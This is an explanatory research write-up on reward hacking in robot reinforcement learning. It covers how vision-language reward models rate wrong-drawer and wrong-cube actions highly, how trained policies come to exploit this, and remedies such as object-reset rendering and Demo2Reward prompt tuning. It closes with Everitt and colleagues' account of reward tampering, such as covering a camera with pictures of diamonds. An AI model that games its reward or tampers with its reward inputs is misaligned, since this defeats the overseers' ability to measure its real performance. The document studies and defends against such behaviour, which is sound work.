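Before practice, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for Robometer and true completion and over three for RoboReward 8B.

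| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The change of 1.6 points could be due to chance, so training on true completion raised only the success rate. With either reward model, the robot got better at the task but also opened the wrong drawer much more often. Someone who tracked only the success rate would think training was going well.

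The difference between the rewards is unlikely to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more runs each for Robometer and true completion. Across all eight runs, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher and successes 4.5 points lower with Robometer than with true completion. The pattern also appeared with a different starting policy and a different drawer layout, though the increase in wrong-object failures was smaller there, at 3.8 points.

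Robometer's recommended training method didn't solve the problem. It rewards progress throughout the attempt and stops the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In drawer attempts from related experiments, this test would have stopped 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes. Training with these rewards again increased wrong-object failures by about 11 points.

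Luo and colleagues then tested the trained policies on a physical Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 with each set of trained policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

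The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The rise in success after training with Robometer could be due to chance. All the practice took place in simulation, so the trials show that the bad habit carries over to a physical robot, but not that a robot would acquire it by practising in the real world. Robometer did make the same mistake with real video, however, giving the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for its successes.

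### Why the accuracy check passes

A standard way to check a reward model is to measure how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

On 512 attempts by the drawer policy before practice, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. However, the failures were a mixture of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, in which the arm usually achieved very little. The overall figure is a weighted average of two separate comparisons:

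overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here λ is 72/424, or 0.17, and the calculation is

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Robometer was therefore good at recognizing hopeless attempts but barely better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. Wrong-object failures were a small part of the test, so they had little effect on the overall AUROC. A model that scored every one of them above every success would still have had an overall AUROC of about 0.76.

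Robometer recognized the action but not whether the robot had opened the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues scored the same videos against "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top drawer averaged only 0.60.

RoboReward 8B made the same error, even though the guidelines for its 1-to-5 scale give handling the wrong object as an example of a 1. It rated the starting policy's wrong-object failures about 4.8 on average, the same as the policy's successes. Luo and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Robometer's mismatched pairs may have been too easy, since a video of a different task usually differs from the instruction in more obvious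 ways.

### Why both outcomes become more common

It may seem odd that training on a flawed reward would improve the robot and make it worse at the same time. The explanation comes from a standard formula for training that raises the reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point. If every attempt with outcome o gets the same score, the best trade-off is

p*(o) ∝ p(o) exp(score/β),

where p(o) is the outcome's share before training and p*(o) its share afterwards. The constant β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the original policy, so a smaller β allows larger changes.

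This example uses the drawer policy's starting rates and a β of 0.5. The invented scores are 0.7 for both successes and wrong-object failures, and 0.2 for other failures.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/β) | Share before × exp(score/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.697 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.572 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 45% |

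The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 2.294. Successes and wrong-object failures both grow by the same factor, about 1.8, while the other failures become less common.

With weak training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.36 in this example. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the hopeless attempts that make up most of the robot's early behaviour. Robometer's actual averages were similar to the invented ones, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

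Stronger training can produce a different result. If wrong-object failures score slightly higher, at 0.75, and β falls to 0.02, the formula gives about 91% wrong-object failures and 9% successes. That is fewer successes than before training, so the robot would first improve and later get worse.

Luo and colleagues observed the second stage in a more restricted experiment, where training could change only which of 24 fixed sets of random noise the policy started from. In two runs with Robometer and GRPO, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

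The formula only redistributes behaviour that the policy already shows, whereas real training can create new behaviour. For the main drawer experiment, it gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula was close for success but noticeably too low for wrong-object failures. Because the researchers set β afterwards to match how much the reward had risen, the formula did not forecast the size of these increases.

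### Predictions for stacking cubes

The direction of the change is easier to predict. Luo and colleagues tested this with a task in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the correct cube instead of with failures in general.

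When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when the decoy was in that position and reduce them when the target was. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one, which Robometer could distinguish from red more easily. Because the policy chose the same position with either decoy, the researchers predicted that the blue decoy would steer it towards the correct cube in both cases.

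| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated the wrong stacks, so their increase came from Robometer's scores. In the other two, Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%.

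These results suggest a test that takes little work and can be done before training. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy 120 to 512 times, label the outcomes and score the videos. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The test's prediction was correct in all nine studies where they tried it, and in seven they made the prediction before training. On a physical robot, a person could label the videos.

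It is difficult to decide which attempts compete with each other. When the target was second, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the overall average of 0.34, so comparing them with all attempts would have predicted an increase. They disappeared instead, because they were competing with correct stacks, which scored 0.73. The user also has to know which failures to look for, since a mistake that nobody thought to label would remain hidden.

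Wrong-object failures didn't increase in every experiment. In the restricted version, which also used an older reward model called LIV, they rose clearly in 11 of 20 training runs. The main experiments cover only two tasks, both with objects that are easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues didn't test SOLE-R1. Its designers reported less reward hacking with it than with GPT-5 or Gemini.

### Putting the other objects back

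Some obvious remedies didn't work. Gentler training only slowed the increase in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but the result was higher for wrong-object failures than for successes.

Their more successful method changes the video. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state and moves every object the instruction doesn't mention back to its original position. It then renders the eight frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm moving beside a cabinet with that drawer still closed. The average score for these failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

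Training on the new frames raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, similar to the results of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, none occurred, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unmentioned object moved more than 1 millimetre, was far too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer by more than that. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

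The method needs a simulator that can restore every object, so it can't directly correct the rewards of a robot practising in a real kitchen. It also hides side effects. If the robot opened the middle drawer and knocked over a vase, the new frames would show the vase standing. And it assumes that the instruction mentions everything the robot should move, which isn't true of instructions such as "tidy the table".

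As another remedy, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator and multiplied its estimate of success by Robometer's. Starting from the policy with the other drawer layout, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But the classifier did equally well without Robometer.

### Tuning the prompt on demonstrations

Demo2Reward changes the reward model's instruction, which can be done without a simulator. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) developed it in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* after a simulated robot exploited Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM. The robot was supposed to fit a nut onto a peg. Its reward kept rising during training, but it never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

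The method starts with a few successful demonstrations, usually three in simulation, in which a person or the simulator has marked when the task is complete. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at different moments. Most of these clips end too early and should count as failures. Qwen3-VL judges the clips, and a second VLM reads some of the mistakes and proposes a more precise instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves

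(share of failures correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes correctly accepted).

The small weight means that rejecting one more percentage point of the failures is worth as much as accepting all the successes instead of none. This makes sense when successes are rare and false positives do more harm than false negatives. But it also makes the search more likely to settle on an instruction that rejects everything, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the best result.

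For the task of picking up a can and putting it in a bin, tuning the instruction reduced the VLM's false positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of real successes the VLM accepted from 100% to 68.8%. If 10% of the clips were successes, only 30% of the clips accepted under the original instruction would have been real successes. After tuning, all the accepted clips were real successes, though the researchers measured this on the same demonstrations they had used for tuning.

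The better instructions also led to better policies. On four simulated tasks, success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than with the untuned VLM, and on some tasks they came close to those with true rewards. RoboReward hardly worked on these tasks, despite its good results with the WidowX arm. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a hand-written success check and about 20 points better than the untuned VLM after 100 attempts.

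Some instructions were odd. One called a blue stick red, which apparently matched how the VLM read the image when the gripper was in front of it. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such an instruction could fail if the camera angle or lighting changed between the demonstrations and practice.

Demo2Reward might not prevent the drawer problem. Its clips come from people or programs doing the right task, so they include unfinished attempts but no attempts with the wrong object. An instruction could therefore reject every failed clip and still accept the wrong drawer. Gumbsch and colleagues didn't test the obvious extension of adding a few videos of wrong-object failures.

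### Exploiting a reward model and tampering with it

People often use "reward hacking" for two different problems. A robot can find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rewards, or it can interfere with how the reward is produced. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls the second problem reward tampering and distinguishes two forms of it.

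An agent can tamper with the reward function, for example by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's input. In one example, an agent earns rewards for collecting diamonds that appear in its camera image. It can get the same reward by sticking pictures of diamonds on the lens.

CriticHack and Demo2Reward show exploitation, not tampering. When the arm opened the upper drawer, the camera recorded the scene accurately and Robometer's code and weights stayed the same, but Robometer gave the wrong result a high score. The robot didn't need to know about Robometer or plan to deceive it, because training reinforced whatever had scored well.

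What counts as tampering is less clear when the input is a video. A gripper may block the camera's view of a drawer during normal operation, but a policy that learned to hold its gripper there because hidden drawers scored well would be closer to tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat it as tampering when the agent changes the relationship between the scene and the observation beyond what the designers intended, which leaves some room for judgement.

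The two problems also need different solutions. A reward model that could reliably tell the drawers apart would remove the incentive to open the wrong one, but it wouldn't stop an agent that could replace the video or change the recorded score. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the raw camera image. An agent that had stuck a picture of a diamond on its lens would presumably know that it hadn't collected one. But this requires an agent with an explicit model of its surroundings and a way to read its beliefs correctly, and the drawer policy has neither.
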